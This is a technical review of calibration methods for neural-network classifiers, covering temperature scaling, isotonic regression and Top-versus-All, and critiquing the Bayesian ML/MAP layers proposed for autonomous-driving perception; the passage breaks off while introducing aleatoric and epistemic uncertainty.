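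Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method in 2017 and tested it on 19 combinations of network and dataset, with calibration sets of 5,000 images for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 18 of them. The exception was a set of news articles on which the ECE was already below 0.01. The ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.013 for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 0.055 to 0.019 for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. Finding the temperature took about ten iterations, a fraction of a second on the hardware of the time.

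Temperature scaling produced similar gains on similar networks in newer experiments. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it reduced the ECE of a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 0.042 to 0.011. It also helps some underconfident networks. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), most of the ImageNet networks were underconfident, and temperature scaling cut the average ECE of the ResNets from 0.153 to 0.027.

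### Corrections with more parameters

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so the new logit for class k is a(k) × logit(k) + b(k). It can correct a network that is too confident about desks and not confident enough about canoes. Matrix scaling computes each new logit from all the old ones, so a high score for "monitor" can raise or lower the score for "desk".

Dirichlet calibration models the predicted probabilities with Dirichlet distributions. The resulting correction has the same form as matrix scaling but works on the logarithms of those probabilities. A penalty on the offsets and on the weights that link different classes limits overfitting.

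With 1,000 classes, temperature scaling has one parameter, vector scaling has 2,000, and matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration have 1,001,000. The extra parameters can make calibration worse. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, matrix scaling overfitted the 5,000 calibration images and raised the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.255. Vector scaling reached 0.013, the same as temperature scaling, and its multipliers were nearly identical for all classes. Guo and colleagues concluded that one number is enough to describe most of the miscalibration in such networks.

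### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the calibration map never falls as confidence rises. It sorts the calibration examples by confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions among nearby examples, merging neighbouring groups wherever the share would otherwise fall.

Suppose a classifier makes six predictions with confidences 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the first and third are wrong. Marking correct predictions 1 and wrong ones 0 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second and third values are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the corrected confidences are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. Even with real calibration sets, which are much larger, different confidences can merge into one value and a corrected probability can be exactly 0. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) notes that cross-entropy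 is infinite if the true label has probability 0.

Isotonic regression's flexibility helps when the errors do not fit a simple formula. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested models that predict which telephone customers will leave. The models were ensembles of decision trees trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome, and their probabilities clustered around two values. Temperature scaling failed to correct this pattern, while isotonic regression was the best of the methods on four of the five models.

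### Many classes and the Top-versus-All method

Isotonic regression handles two outcomes. The usual extension to more classes treats each class as a separate question ("desk or not?"), fits one map per class and rescales the results to sum to one. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* points out that an ImageNet calibration set of 25,000 images then has only 25 positive examples per class. The separate corrections can also change which class scores highest, and so reduce accuracy.

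That paper's alternative, Top-versus-All, replaces the thousand questions with the single question of whether the network's prediction is correct. For each calibration example, it keeps only the confidence in the predicted class and marks the prediction 1 if it matches the label and 0 if not. Any two-outcome method can then fit a map from confidence to the probability of being correct, without changing the predicted class. At 80% accuracy, the 25,000 images provide 20,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples.

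Top-versus-All also changes how temperature scaling handles wrong predictions. Ordinary cross-entropy rewards a higher probability for the labelled class, so it lowers confidence in a wrong prediction only indirectly. Under Top-versus-All, a wrong prediction with confidence s adds −log(1 − s) to the loss, which directly penalises high confidence. The table shows the resulting ECE.

| Correction | ResNets, ImageNet | Vision Transformers, ImageNet | Vision Transformer, ImageNet-21K (10,450 classes) |
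|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.089 |
| Temperature scaling, Top-versus-All | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.066 |
| Vector scaling | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.082 |
| Isotonic regression, one map per class | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Isotonic regression, Top-versus-All | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Temperature scaling worked for the ResNets, but it barely helped the Vision Transformers on ImageNet and made the one on ImageNet-21K worse. Isotonic regression with Top-versus-All did well throughout, but it corrects only the confidence in the top class and discards the other probabilities. For a photograph of a desk and a monitor, it can estimate how often a prediction like "desk" matches the label, but it gives no probability for "monitor".

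### Which correction works best

The largest recent comparison, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), favours smooth corrections over stepped ones such as isotonic regression. It tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. It ranked the methods by the change in the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, summed over the classes. It did not use the ECE because a method can lower the ECE while making the predictions worse. For example, a network that predicted the overall class frequencies for every input would be well calibrated but useless for telling inputs apart.

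In their results on two-class tabular data, histogram binning, which sorts predictions into groups and gives every member of a group the same probability, improved the ECE more than any other method when the groups had equal numbers of examples. However, it also had the worst Brier score and lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Because the ECE is itself calculated by grouping predictions, methods that group them tend to score better on it. The ECE figures for isotonic regression above may therefore overstate its benefit somewhat, though *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports that Top-versus-All mostly lowers the Brier score too, except with isotonic regression.

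On image datasets with several classes, the uncorrected network beat fewer than 20% of the competing methods on average. Structured matrix scaling did best, beating about 95%. It has as many parameters as plain matrix scaling but adjusts its penalties to the number of classes and calibration examples. Plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improved on temperature scaling, which suggests that the penalties matter more than the number of parameters. Berta and colleagues developed structured matrix scaling themselves, but they have published the data and code for others to check.

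On ImageNet, structured matrix scaling was too slow to run. Ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and a uniform distribution, performed best there. For recent models on tabular data with several classes, no method meaningfully improved the average Brier score. The case for post-hoc correction is therefore much stronger for image networks than for models that are already well calibrated.

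### What one temperature cannot do

Suppose a photograph shows a desk and a monitor, and the network's logits are 8 for "desk", 6 for "monitor" and 0 for "zebra".

| Temperature | Desk | Monitor | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 21 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The probability ratio of "desk" to "monitor" is e^(2/T), and that of "monitor" to "zebra" is e^(6/T). Both approach 1 only as T grows. At a temperature of about 21, "desk" is still 10% more probable than "monitor", and the absent zebra has a probability of 0.26. "Desk" is more probable than "monitor" at every temperature, and the probability of "monitor" never exceeds 0.37.

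Better labels for the calibration set would not solve this problem. If every calibration photograph had these logits and annotators labeled 60% of them "desk" and 40% "monitor", the best temperature would be 2.4. The probabilities would then be 0.68 for "desk", 0.30 for "monitor" and 0.03 for "zebra", a compromise between matching the 60:40 split and keeping the probability of "zebra" low.

Other corrections can match the split. If vector scaling subtracts 1.6 from the "desk" logit, the probabilities become 0.60, 0.40 and 0.001. But it makes the same subtraction for every photograph. One that shows only a desk, with logits of 5, 4 and 0, would then get 0.35 for "desk" and 0.64 for "monitor", so the network would misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly before.

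*Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that learns an upper and a lower limit for all probabilities. When a class hits the upper limit, the method distributes the excess among the other classes in proportion to their original probabilities. With an upper limit of 0.5, the photograph of the desk and monitor gets 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, so the two objects present have almost equal probabilities and the zebra's stays near zero. But under the same limit, a photograph of a desk alone, with logits of 8, 0 and 0, would get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The method can use only the logits to distinguish a photograph of two objects from a photograph of one.

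All these corrections also leave the softmax probabilities summing to one, so marking both objects as present would still require sigmoid outputs, which need their own calibration.

### Average calibration and single examples

The ECE describes groups of predictions. Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.8 to 100 photographs. Fifty are clear, and its prediction is certain to match the label. The other fifty are ambiguous, and it matches with probability 0.6. On average 80 predictions are correct, so the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, but the confidence is wrong by 0.2 for every photograph.

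Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, use the term "pointwise calibration error" for the difference between the network's confidence on one example and the true probability that its prediction is correct. We can't measure this error directly with ordinary data, because a single label shows whether the prediction was right but not how probable that was. A low ECE doesn't show that any particular confidence is trustworthy, because overconfidence on some examples can cancel underconfidence on others.

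Post-hoc methods use only the network's scores, so they cannot distinguish between images with the same logits. If a photograph of a desk and monitor has the same logits as one of a half-hidden object, both get the same corrected probabilities, however large the calibration set.

Changes to training can remove some errors that temperature scaling does not correct. Horowitz and Gal added a penalty that pulls together the predictions for neighbours, which are examples the network represents similarly. They then applied temperature scaling to this network and to networks trained with seven other losses. Their network had the lowest cross-entropy in seven of eight image and tabular settings. The penalty reduces errors that differ between neighbours, and the temperature corrects the overconfidence that neighbours share. The penalty works only where neighbours have similar chances of being classified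 correctly.

### Choosing which predictions to reject

One use of confidence is to reject doubtful predictions and send them to a person. This works best when the wrong predictions have the lowest confidence. A correction that raises or lowers confidences without changing their order doesn't change which examples are rejected first. It can still help with choosing the cut-off, because after the correction the average confidence of the accepted predictions estimates their accuracy.

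Temperature scaling can change how examples rank by confidence, even though it never changes the order of classes within an example. At temperature 1, the photograph with logits 8, 6 and 0 has a confidence of 0.88 and another with logits 3, 0 and 0 has 0.91, so the first would be rejected sooner. At temperature 4, their confidences are 0.57 and 0.51, so the second would be rejected sooner. The new ranking is better only if the second prediction is more likely to be wrong, which the fitting procedure does not check.

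Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, cite earlier work in which temperature scaling improved rejection for some ImageNet classifiers and worsened it for others. In their own study of 84 ImageNet classifiers, they instead subtracted the average logit from all the logits for each image, divided the results by a measure of their overall size, and used the largest value as the confidence. Logits of 8, 6 and 0 then get the same score as logits of 4, 3 and 0, although the softmax confidences are 0.88 and 0.72 respectively. The developer tunes the measure of size to improve rejection rather than calibration.

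EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network, could not reach an error rate of 2% however many predictions it rejected, because it made some mistakes with very high confidence. With the new score, it reached 2% while accepting 55.3% of the images. Across the 84 networks, the gains persisted on changed data, and after tuning, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined how well rejection worked. But the score is not a probability, so it doesn't replace calibration when someone needs to know how likely a mistake is.

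*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* recommends histogram binning with Top-versus-All for the lowest ECE. For ranking predictions, it recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression, because binning gives many examples the same confidence.

Co-occurring classes complicate rejection further. At temperature 4, the classifier's confidence on the photograph of the desk and monitor is 0.57, so the photograph might go to a person for review even though either label would be correct.

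### When the data change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration data come from the same source as the data the classifier is later used on. In practice, the data can change with the camera, the hospital or the weather. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), which is about human disagreement over labels, cites a 2019 result by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration gets worse on changed data even when the classifier keeps some of its accuracy.

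A temperature fitted on clean images does not account for such changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures for satellite-image models on clear images and tested them on images with added cloud. At a moderate level of cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. Hekler and colleagues found that post-hoc methods worked well on mildly degraded images, helped less as the damage increased, and could make calibration worse when the damage was severe. This was clearest for EVA, one of the newer networks that start out underconfident. A likely reason is that correcting the underconfidence removes a margin that would have offset the later fall in accuracy.

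The broadest evidence on realistic changes in data comes from *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and wildlife photographs from different places, and compared post-hoc methods on familiar and changed data. For a single model, the most effective step was adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary examples. Temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a method designed for changed data.

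No class is correct for a picture of a texture, so the additions probably work by making the corrected scores less confident. That would also explain why, on several tasks, calibration improved on changed data but got worse on familiar data. A developer who expects the data to stay the same has little reason to accept this trade-off, but one about to install the model in a new hospital may well accept it.

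Roschewitz and colleagues also tested whether developers still need special training losses if they correct the scores afterwards. Without correction, networks trained with both label smoothing and a confidence penalty had the lowest ECE on changed data in seven of the eight tasks. After post-hoc correction, no training loss consistently beat plain cross-entropy. Starting from a network pretrained on a very large image collection helped with every correction they tried.

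## The case for Bayesian layers on a trained network's scores

Temperature scaling and its relatives keep the softmax and adjust the logits that go into it. Between 2020 and 2023, a group of researchers in Portugal, Brazil and Britain proposed discarding the softmax instead. They worked on perception for self-driving cars, where a confident false alarm or a misread obstacle can cause an accident. Their fullest account, *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Melotti, Premebida and colleagues, 2022), replaces the last step of a trained network with either a maximum likelihood (ML) layer or a MAP layer. Unlike MAP training, which uses a prior to choose the weights, these layers leave the weights unchanged and apply Bayes' rule to the logits.

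### From logits to scores

Take a network that sorts road users into pedestrians, cars and cyclists. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training set and record the logits.
2. For each class, make a histogram of that class's logits and normalise it, so that the height of a bar shows how common the logits in its range are.
3. For each class, also compute the mean and variance of the logits, which define a normal distribution.
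4. For a new object, look up the pedestrian logit in the pedestrian histogram, the car logit in the car histogram and the cyclist logit in the cyclist histogram. The bar heights serve as the likelihoods.
5. For the MAP layer only, multiply each height by the value of that class's normal curve at the same logit. This value serves as the prior.
6. Add a small constant λ to each result and divide by the total, so that the scores sum to one.

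If h is the bar height for a class and g is the value of its normal curve, the scores are

ML score of class k = (h(k) + λ) / sum of (h + λ) over all classes

MAP score of class k = (h(k) × g(k) + λ) / sum of (h × g + λ) over all classes

The class with the highest score is the prediction. The additive smoothing constant λ prevents a logit that falls in an empty part of the histogram from getting a score of exactly zero.

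Melotti (2022), in *Reducing Overconfident Predictions in Multimodality Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis on the same method, works through an example without smoothing:

| | Pedestrian | Car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3.16 | 27.36 | 3.65 |
| Bar height | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.155 |
| ML score | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

A softmax would have given "car" a probability of almost exactly 1. The ML layer predicts "cyclist" because 3.65 is a common logit for that class, while 27.36 is an uncommon one for cars. The example is only meant to illustrate the arithmetic, but it shows that a higher logit does not always produce a higher score. The layers can therefore change the predicted class, which temperature scaling never does.

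### Why replace the softmax

Softmax outputs cluster near 0 and 1, even when the prediction is wrong, while the logits are spread much more smoothly. Melotti and colleagues conclude that the logits are a better basis for a probability distribution. They argue that scaling scores to sum to one does not make them probabilities, and that a probabilistic output should come from explicitly modelled distributions.

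They chose a normal distribution for the prior because it has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. They take this to express high uncertainty before the network processes the object, which should reduce overconfidence. They also expect the histogram and the normal curve to capture complementary information about the same logits. The method takes little compute, since it needs no retraining and only one pass through the network per object.

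The strongest reason to add Bayesian layers is that trained networks can be overconfident about unfamiliar objects. In *Probabilistic Approach for Road-Users Detection*, Melotti, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained six networks on the three road-user classes, ranging from LeNet, a small design from 1989, to a Vision Transformer. When shown a piece of vegetation, all six assigned it to one of the three classes with a score close to 1. The researchers then tried existing remedies on one network, including temperature scaling, label smoothing, the confidence penalty and two methods that treat the network's weights as uncertain, but most of the unfamiliar objects still received extreme scores.

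Softmax confidence keeps rising as one logit increases relative to the others, even if that logit goes far beyond anything in the training data. A histogram gives such a logit a low value because it is unusual. The layers could therefore help check whether an object's logits resemble those of familiar objects.

### Results on cropped road users

Melotti and colleagues tested the layers on KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car with a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). They cropped single objects from 7,481 frames, 21,955 for training and 10,454 for testing. They did the same with Lyft Level 5, a larger driving dataset with more than 200,000 test objects. On each dataset, they trained a version of the Inception V3 network on camera images and another on range images, in which lidar distances replace colours.

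They also showed the networks unfamiliar objects, such as trams, trucks, vans, trees, lampposts and seated people. They argue that a consistent classifier would give each of the three classes a score of 1/3 for these objects. The table lists the results in the order softmax, ML layer, MAP layer. The F-score combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of objects found, and a perfect score is 100.

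| Test | F-score | False positive rate (%) | Mean top score on unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, camera | 95.89, 94.85, 95.07 | 1.60, 1.21, 1.19 | 0.983, 0.708, 0.397 |
| KITTI, range | 90.29, 89.70, 89.50 | 2.73, 2.64, 2.60 | 0.970, 0.692, 0.394 |
| Lyft, camera | 92.85, 92.84, 92.91 | 2.40, 2.16, 1.98 | 0.996, 0.454, 0.375 |
| Lyft, range | 90.16, 89.91, 89.94 | 2.17, 1.78, 1.76 | 0.996, 0.502, 0.374 |

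Scores fall sharply on unfamiliar objects and also fall on false positives. For KITTI camera images, the mean score of a false positive drops from 0.853 to 0.487 with the ML layer and to 0.359 with the MAP layer. Accuracy falls slightly on Lyft and more noticeably on KITTI camera images, where the ML layer lowers the F-score from 95.89 to 94.85, increasing its distance from 100 by a quarter.

With three classes, the top score cannot be below 1/3, so a mean of 0.359 on false positives or 0.397 on unfamiliar objects is close to the lowest value the layer can produce. That would be welcome if correct predictions kept high scores, but the published table does not give their mean score in these tests. The low means could therefore reflect either better recognition of doubtful cases or a flattening of all scores.

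The choice of unfamiliar objects also matters. Of the 4,786 unfamiliar objects in KITTI, 2,914 are vans, and vans, trucks and trams together make up 94%. "Car" is a reasonable answer for a van when the only alternatives are "pedestrian" and "cyclist". A driving system that ignored the van because its score was only 0.4 would be less safe. A target of 1/3 for every class makes more sense for the 45 trees, lampposts and signposts.

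### Results on object detectors

A detector has to find the objects in a scene as well as classify them. Melotti and colleagues applied the layers to two detectors on KITTI. YOLOv4 works on images, and SECOND works on three-dimensional lidar point clouds. For YOLOv4 they used camera images, range images and reflectance images, which show how strongly each surface returns the laser light. YOLOv4 normally computes class scores with sigmoids and multiplies them by an "objectness" score, its estimate of whether a box contains any object. The new layers replaced only the sigmoids.

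| Detector and input | Mean score of true positives | Mean score of false positives | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, camera | 0.947, 0.950, 0.950 | 0.788, 0.806, 0.806 | 0.007, 0.005, 0.005 |
| YOLOv4, range | 0.974, 0.940, 0.955 | 0.867, 0.780, 0.786 | 0.036, 0.013, 0.027 |
| YOLOv4, reflectance | 0.970, 0.934, 0.951 | 0.872, 0.795, 0.817 | 0.031, 0.013, 0.031 |
| SECOND, lidar points | 0.860, 0.570, 0.310 | 0.258, 0.161, 0.091 | 0.196, 0.323, 0.208 |

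Each cell lists results for the original detector, the ML layer and the MAP layer, in that order. On range and reflectance images, the layers lowered confidence more for false positives than for true positives, as intended. On camera images, they slightly raised confidence in false positives, which contradicts the paper's general conclusion that the layers reduce overconfidence in false positives.

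The SECOND results show why lowering the scores of false positives is not enough. The ML layer cut the mean score of false positives by 38%, but it also cut that of true positives by 34%. The MAP layer cut them by 65% and 64%. The ratio between the two means barely changed, and a system that acted only on scores above 0.5 would now ignore a correct detection with an average score.

The layers also affected how well the detectors found objects. The usual measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. For YOLOv4 on camera images, the size of the gain differs between papers. In the 2022 paper, Melotti and colleagues reported that the score for cyclists in KITTI's "easy" category rose from 43.2 to 53.4 with the ML layer and 53.6 with the MAP layer. In the separate detection study, which divided the frames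 in the same proportions, it rose only from 45.5 to 47.2 with either layer. The score for pedestrians of moderate difficulty fell slightly, from 52.3 to 51.3 with the ML layer and 51.2 with the MAP layer.

Melotti and colleagues describe SECOND's loss of performance as slight. This fits most of the MAP results, which include tiny gains for pedestrians, but not the ML results. In three-dimensional detection of easy cars, the area fell from 91.8 to 79.4 with the ML layer and to 87.3 with the MAP layer. They suggest that SECOND gained little because it already had few high-scoring false positives.

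### The "prior" is a second likelihood

In Bayes' rule, the prior probability of a class is its probability before anyone looks at the object, so it must be the same for every object in a given setting. In the KITTI training set, 82% of the objects are cars, 13% are pedestrians and 5% are cyclists, and these shares would be a natural choice for the priors. A developer who expected a different mix of traffic could choose other values.

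The MAP layer's "prior" is the height of a normal curve at the logit of the object being classified, so it changes from one object to the next. Like the histogram, it measures how typical that logit is for the class. The layer therefore multiplies two estimates of the same likelihood, made from the same training logits, and includes no information about how common the classes are.

The difference can change the prediction. If we multiply the bar heights in the thesis example by the true class shares, the scores become 0.30 for "pedestrian", 0.44 for "car" and 0.26 for "cyclist", so the prediction is now "car" instead of "cyclist".

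The argument from entropy has the same flaw. A normal curve with a large variance represents uncertainty about a logit's value, but the prior should represent uncertainty about the class. The class prior with the highest entropy gives each class a probability of 1/3, which is already implicit in the ML layer. Melotti and colleagues write that uniform distributions for both the prior and the likelihood would produce results similar to the softmax, but by their own formula, equal values for all classes would give every class a score of 1/3, whatever the logits were.

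Using the same evidence twice should normally make a classifier more confident. If the normal curve matched the histogram exactly, the MAP layer would square each bar height, and the scores in the thesis example would go from 0.28, 0.06 and 0.66 to 0.15, 0.01 and 0.84. The published MAP scores are lower than the ML scores in most of the tests, so something else must be reducing them. Disagreement between the curve and the histogram may be part of the reason.

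A variant in Melotti's thesis replaces the normal curve with a kernel density estimate, which averages many small bell curves centred on the training logits and can follow a histogram more closely. On unfamiliar objects in KITTI camera images, the MAP layer's mean score was 0.740 with this estimate and 0.388 with the normal curve. The ML layer, which has no prior, scored 0.650 in the kernel density results and 0.708 in the normal curve results, so other settings must have changed as well. Even so, a MAP score that nearly doubles with a different estimate of the same density is hard to interpret as a probability.

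The layers' likelihoods are also not comparable across classes. Bayes' rule compares the density of the same observation under each class, and here that observation is the full list of three logits. The layers instead compare the density of the pedestrian logit among pedestrians with the density of the car logit among cars. These are densities of different quantities, so dividing each by their sum does not give the probability of a class.

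Melotti also weakens the contrast with the softmax by showing that it is exactly Bayes' rule when each logit equals the logarithm of the product of the likelihood and the prior. Conversely, the ML and MAP scores are the softmax of log(h + λ) and log(h × g + λ), respectively. Mathematically, the layers are therefore post-hoc corrections that pass each logit through its own fitted curve before applying the softmax, as vector scaling does with straight lines. As with any such correction, only comparing the resulting probabilities with observed frequencies can show whether they are trustworthy.

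### What the smoothing constant does

Melotti and colleagues set λ to 0.01 in all the classification tests above. That sounds small, but what matters is its size relative to the bar heights, and for the MAP layer relative to the product of two small numbers. Suppose an object has bar heights of 0.05, 0.005 and 0.001, and the normal curves give the same three values. The top score then depends on λ as follows:

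| λ | ML layer | MAP layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Without smoothing, the MAP layer is the more confident of the two. With λ = 0.01, its three products are 0.0025, 0.000025 and 0.000001, all much smaller than λ, so every class gets nearly the same score. The values in that row, 0.70 and 0.38, are close to the reported means of 0.708 and 0.397 on unfamiliar objects. I chose the heights to illustrate the effect, so the example shows only that smoothing could have produced the published results.

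The published tests offer some evidence that it did. In the thesis, the MAP layer used λ = 0.000001 on KITTI range images and gave unfamiliar objects a mean score of 0.672. In the 2022 paper, with λ = 0.01, the mean was 0.394, although the bins and the trained network also differed. The YOLOv4 results are consistent with this pattern. On camera images, where false positives became more confident, λ was 0.0000016 for the ML layer and 0.00000001 for the MAP layer. On range and reflectance images, where the ML layer lowered the scores of false positives, its λ was 0.0013.

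Melotti and colleagues themselves report in an appendix that, with another network, EfficientNetB1, and the number of bins kept at 19, the scores on unfamiliar objects moved away from 0 and 1 as λ grew. They present this as a useful way to choose λ. But smoothing lowers scores without needing any information about whether an object is familiar.

A low mean score on unfamiliar objects proves little, because simple rescaling can produce one. Adding 3.07 to each of the original softmax probabilities and dividing by the new total turns a top score s into (s + 3.07)/10.21. A mean of 0.983 then becomes 0.397, exactly the MAP layer's result on unfamiliar objects in KITTI camera images. The order of the classes never changes, so the F-score stays at 95.89 instead of falling to 95.07. But the rescaling does not help recognise unfamiliar objects, because it squeezes all top scores into the range from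 0.333 to 0.399 and leaves their order unchanged. A convincing test of the layers would measure how well their scores separate familiar from unfamiliar objects.

### Tuning and the comparison with temperature scaling

There is also no principled way to set the number of bins. Few bins give a coarse histogram, and many give a jagged one in which a tiny change in a logit can change the score abruptly. Melotti and colleagues used 25 bins in most of the classification tests and 30 for Lyft range images. They chose both the number of bins and λ by hand, aiming to smooth the scores without harming the results. In the thesis, the number of bins ranged from 3 to 35, depending on the sensor and class.

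This freedom in choosing settings makes it hard to attribute an improvement to Bayes' rule. Temperature scaling has one setting and a standard way to fit it, while the ML and MAP layers have at least two settings, chosen partly for the smoothness the method is supposed to produce.

In their 2022 paper, Melotti and colleagues compare the layers with temperature scaling on familiar objects, using fitted temperatures between 1.31 and 2.46. They report the ECE and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions. The layers reduced calibration error relative to the uncorrected network. But they do not conclude that either approach is better, because no method had the lowest value on both measures. On this evidence, the layers have no clear calibration advantage over temperature scaling, which is simpler and cannot reduce accuracy.

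### A later version with cumulative distributions

*Reducing the False Positive Rate Using Bayesian Inference in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Melotti, Bastos and colleagues, 2023) changes several parts of the method. It replaces the densities with cumulative distributions, which give the share of training logits at or below a given value. A higher car logit can therefore no longer lower the score for "car", as it did in the thesis example. But a cumulative share is not a likelihood, so the new version is even further from Bayes' rule.

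They also swapped the two models' roles, so the likelihood now comes from a kernel density estimate and the "prior" from a histogram. They based this choice on preliminary experiments and say the reverse could also be valid. A real prior and a real likelihood measure different things and could not be swapped this way.

The tuning is more systematic. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far, searched for values that gave both a high F-score and a low false positive rate. Across five networks on KITTI, both layers lowered the false positive rate:

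| Network | False positive rate (%) | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, camera | 0.720, 0.682, 0.675 | 97.38, 97.16, 97.05 |
| NasNet, camera | 0.720, 0.715, 0.703 | 96.98, 96.81, 97.08 |
| EfficientNet, camera | 0.455, 0.338, 0.385 | 98.44, 98.14, 98.32 |
| PointNet, lidar points | 5.36, 4.45, 4.49 | 80.39, 80.00, 80.10 |
| PointNet++, lidar points | 2.66, 2.31, 2.35 | 92.51, 92.17, 92.03 |

The order is again softmax, ML layer, MAP layer. The reductions are consistent, and the largest, for EfficientNet with the ML layer, is about a quarter. But the F-score fell in nine of the ten comparisons, so the layers mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. The study did not test unfamiliar objects, although handling them had been the main reason for the method. Some of its researchers also worked on the earlier papers, so it is not an independent replication.

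### Why the layers cannot represent co-occurring classes

In the classification tests, each crop has one of three mutually exclusive labels. A crop of a cyclist shows a person, but "pedestrian" still counts as a mistake. In full street scenes, a detector draws a separate box around each object, and the layers divide the score within each box among the classes. None of the experiments tests whether the layers can recognise two correct classes for the same example.

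The bar heights could in principle help distinguish a photograph of two objects from one of a single ambiguous object. Suppose a photograph of a desk and a monitor produces typical logits for both, with heights of 0.10 for "desk", 0.10 for "monitor" and 0.001 for "zebra". A half-hidden object that could be either might produce less typical logits, with heights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0001. The second set of heights is a tenth as large, but without smoothing the ML layer gives both photographs the same scores (0.498, 0.498 and 0.005) because it divides each height by the total.

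With λ = 0.01, the scores do differ: they are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05 for the photograph with two visible objects, and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 for the one with a half-hidden object. But the layer's greater uncertainty about the second photograph appears as a higher score for a zebra, which is in neither photograph, and the layer still cannot give both visible objects a score near 1.

YOLOv4's sigmoids score each class separately, so two classes can both score highly for the same box. The ML and MAP layers lose this advantage because their class scores must sum to a fixed total, as in a softmax.

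## The case for distributions over predictions: Bayesian networks, ensembles and Dirichlet outputs

A MAP layer, like MAP training, gives one set of weights and one prediction per example. But many sets of weights usually fit the training data about equally well. Networks with these different weights may agree on familiar examples and disagree on unfamiliar ones, and the output of a single network doesn't show this disagreement. Some methods therefore average the predictions of many networks, while others train one network to output a distribution over predictions directly.

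### Averaging over plausible weights

A Bayesian network starts from the same product of likelihood and prior as MAP training, but it keeps the whole posterior distribution over the weights w instead of only its peak. Its prediction for an input x is

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions from every possible setting of the weights, and settings that are more probable given the data count for more.

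The one-weight classifier trained on two examples, at x = +1 and x = −1, shows the difference. With a prior variance of 1, its MAP weight is 0.67, which gives a confidence of 0.999 at x = 10, far outside the training data. But two examples hardly rule out a weight of 0.1, which would give a confidence of 0.73, or a slightly negative weight, which would reverse the prediction.

The integral has no exact solution for a neural network. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution in four steps:

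1. Train the network as usual to find the MAP weights.
2. Measure the curvature of the training loss at those weights, which is how quickly the loss rises as they change.
3. Centre a normal distribution on the MAP weights, with the inverse of the curvature as its variance. Weights that the data barely constrain get a large variance.
4. Draw many sets of weights from this distribution and average their predictions.

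In the one-weight classifier, the curvature is 1.45, so the variance is 0.69.

| Input x | Confidence with the MAP weight | Confidence after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.79 |

Averaging barely changes the prediction near the data, but it stops the confidence from approaching 1 far away. There, only the sign of the weight matters, so the confidence approaches the probability that the weight is positive. That probability is 0.79 under the approximation, close to the exact posterior's 0.80. In 2020, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved a similar limit for a common type of two-class neural network in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. Applying the approximation to the last layer alone is enough, which makes it practical for large networks, whose full curvature matrix is too big to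 compute.

The protection weakens as the amount of data grows. With 100 copies of each training example, the posterior becomes so narrow that the averaged confidence at x = 100 is again almost 1. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about the weight, but not for uncertainty about whether the same simple formula holds far from the data.

### Doubt about the model and doubt in the data

A set of predictions also makes it possible to separate two sources of uncertainty. Researchers call doubt in the data aleatoric uncertainty. It remains even if one knows the true probabilities, as with a half-hidden object. Doubt about the model, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could supply. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, gives the standard way to split them:

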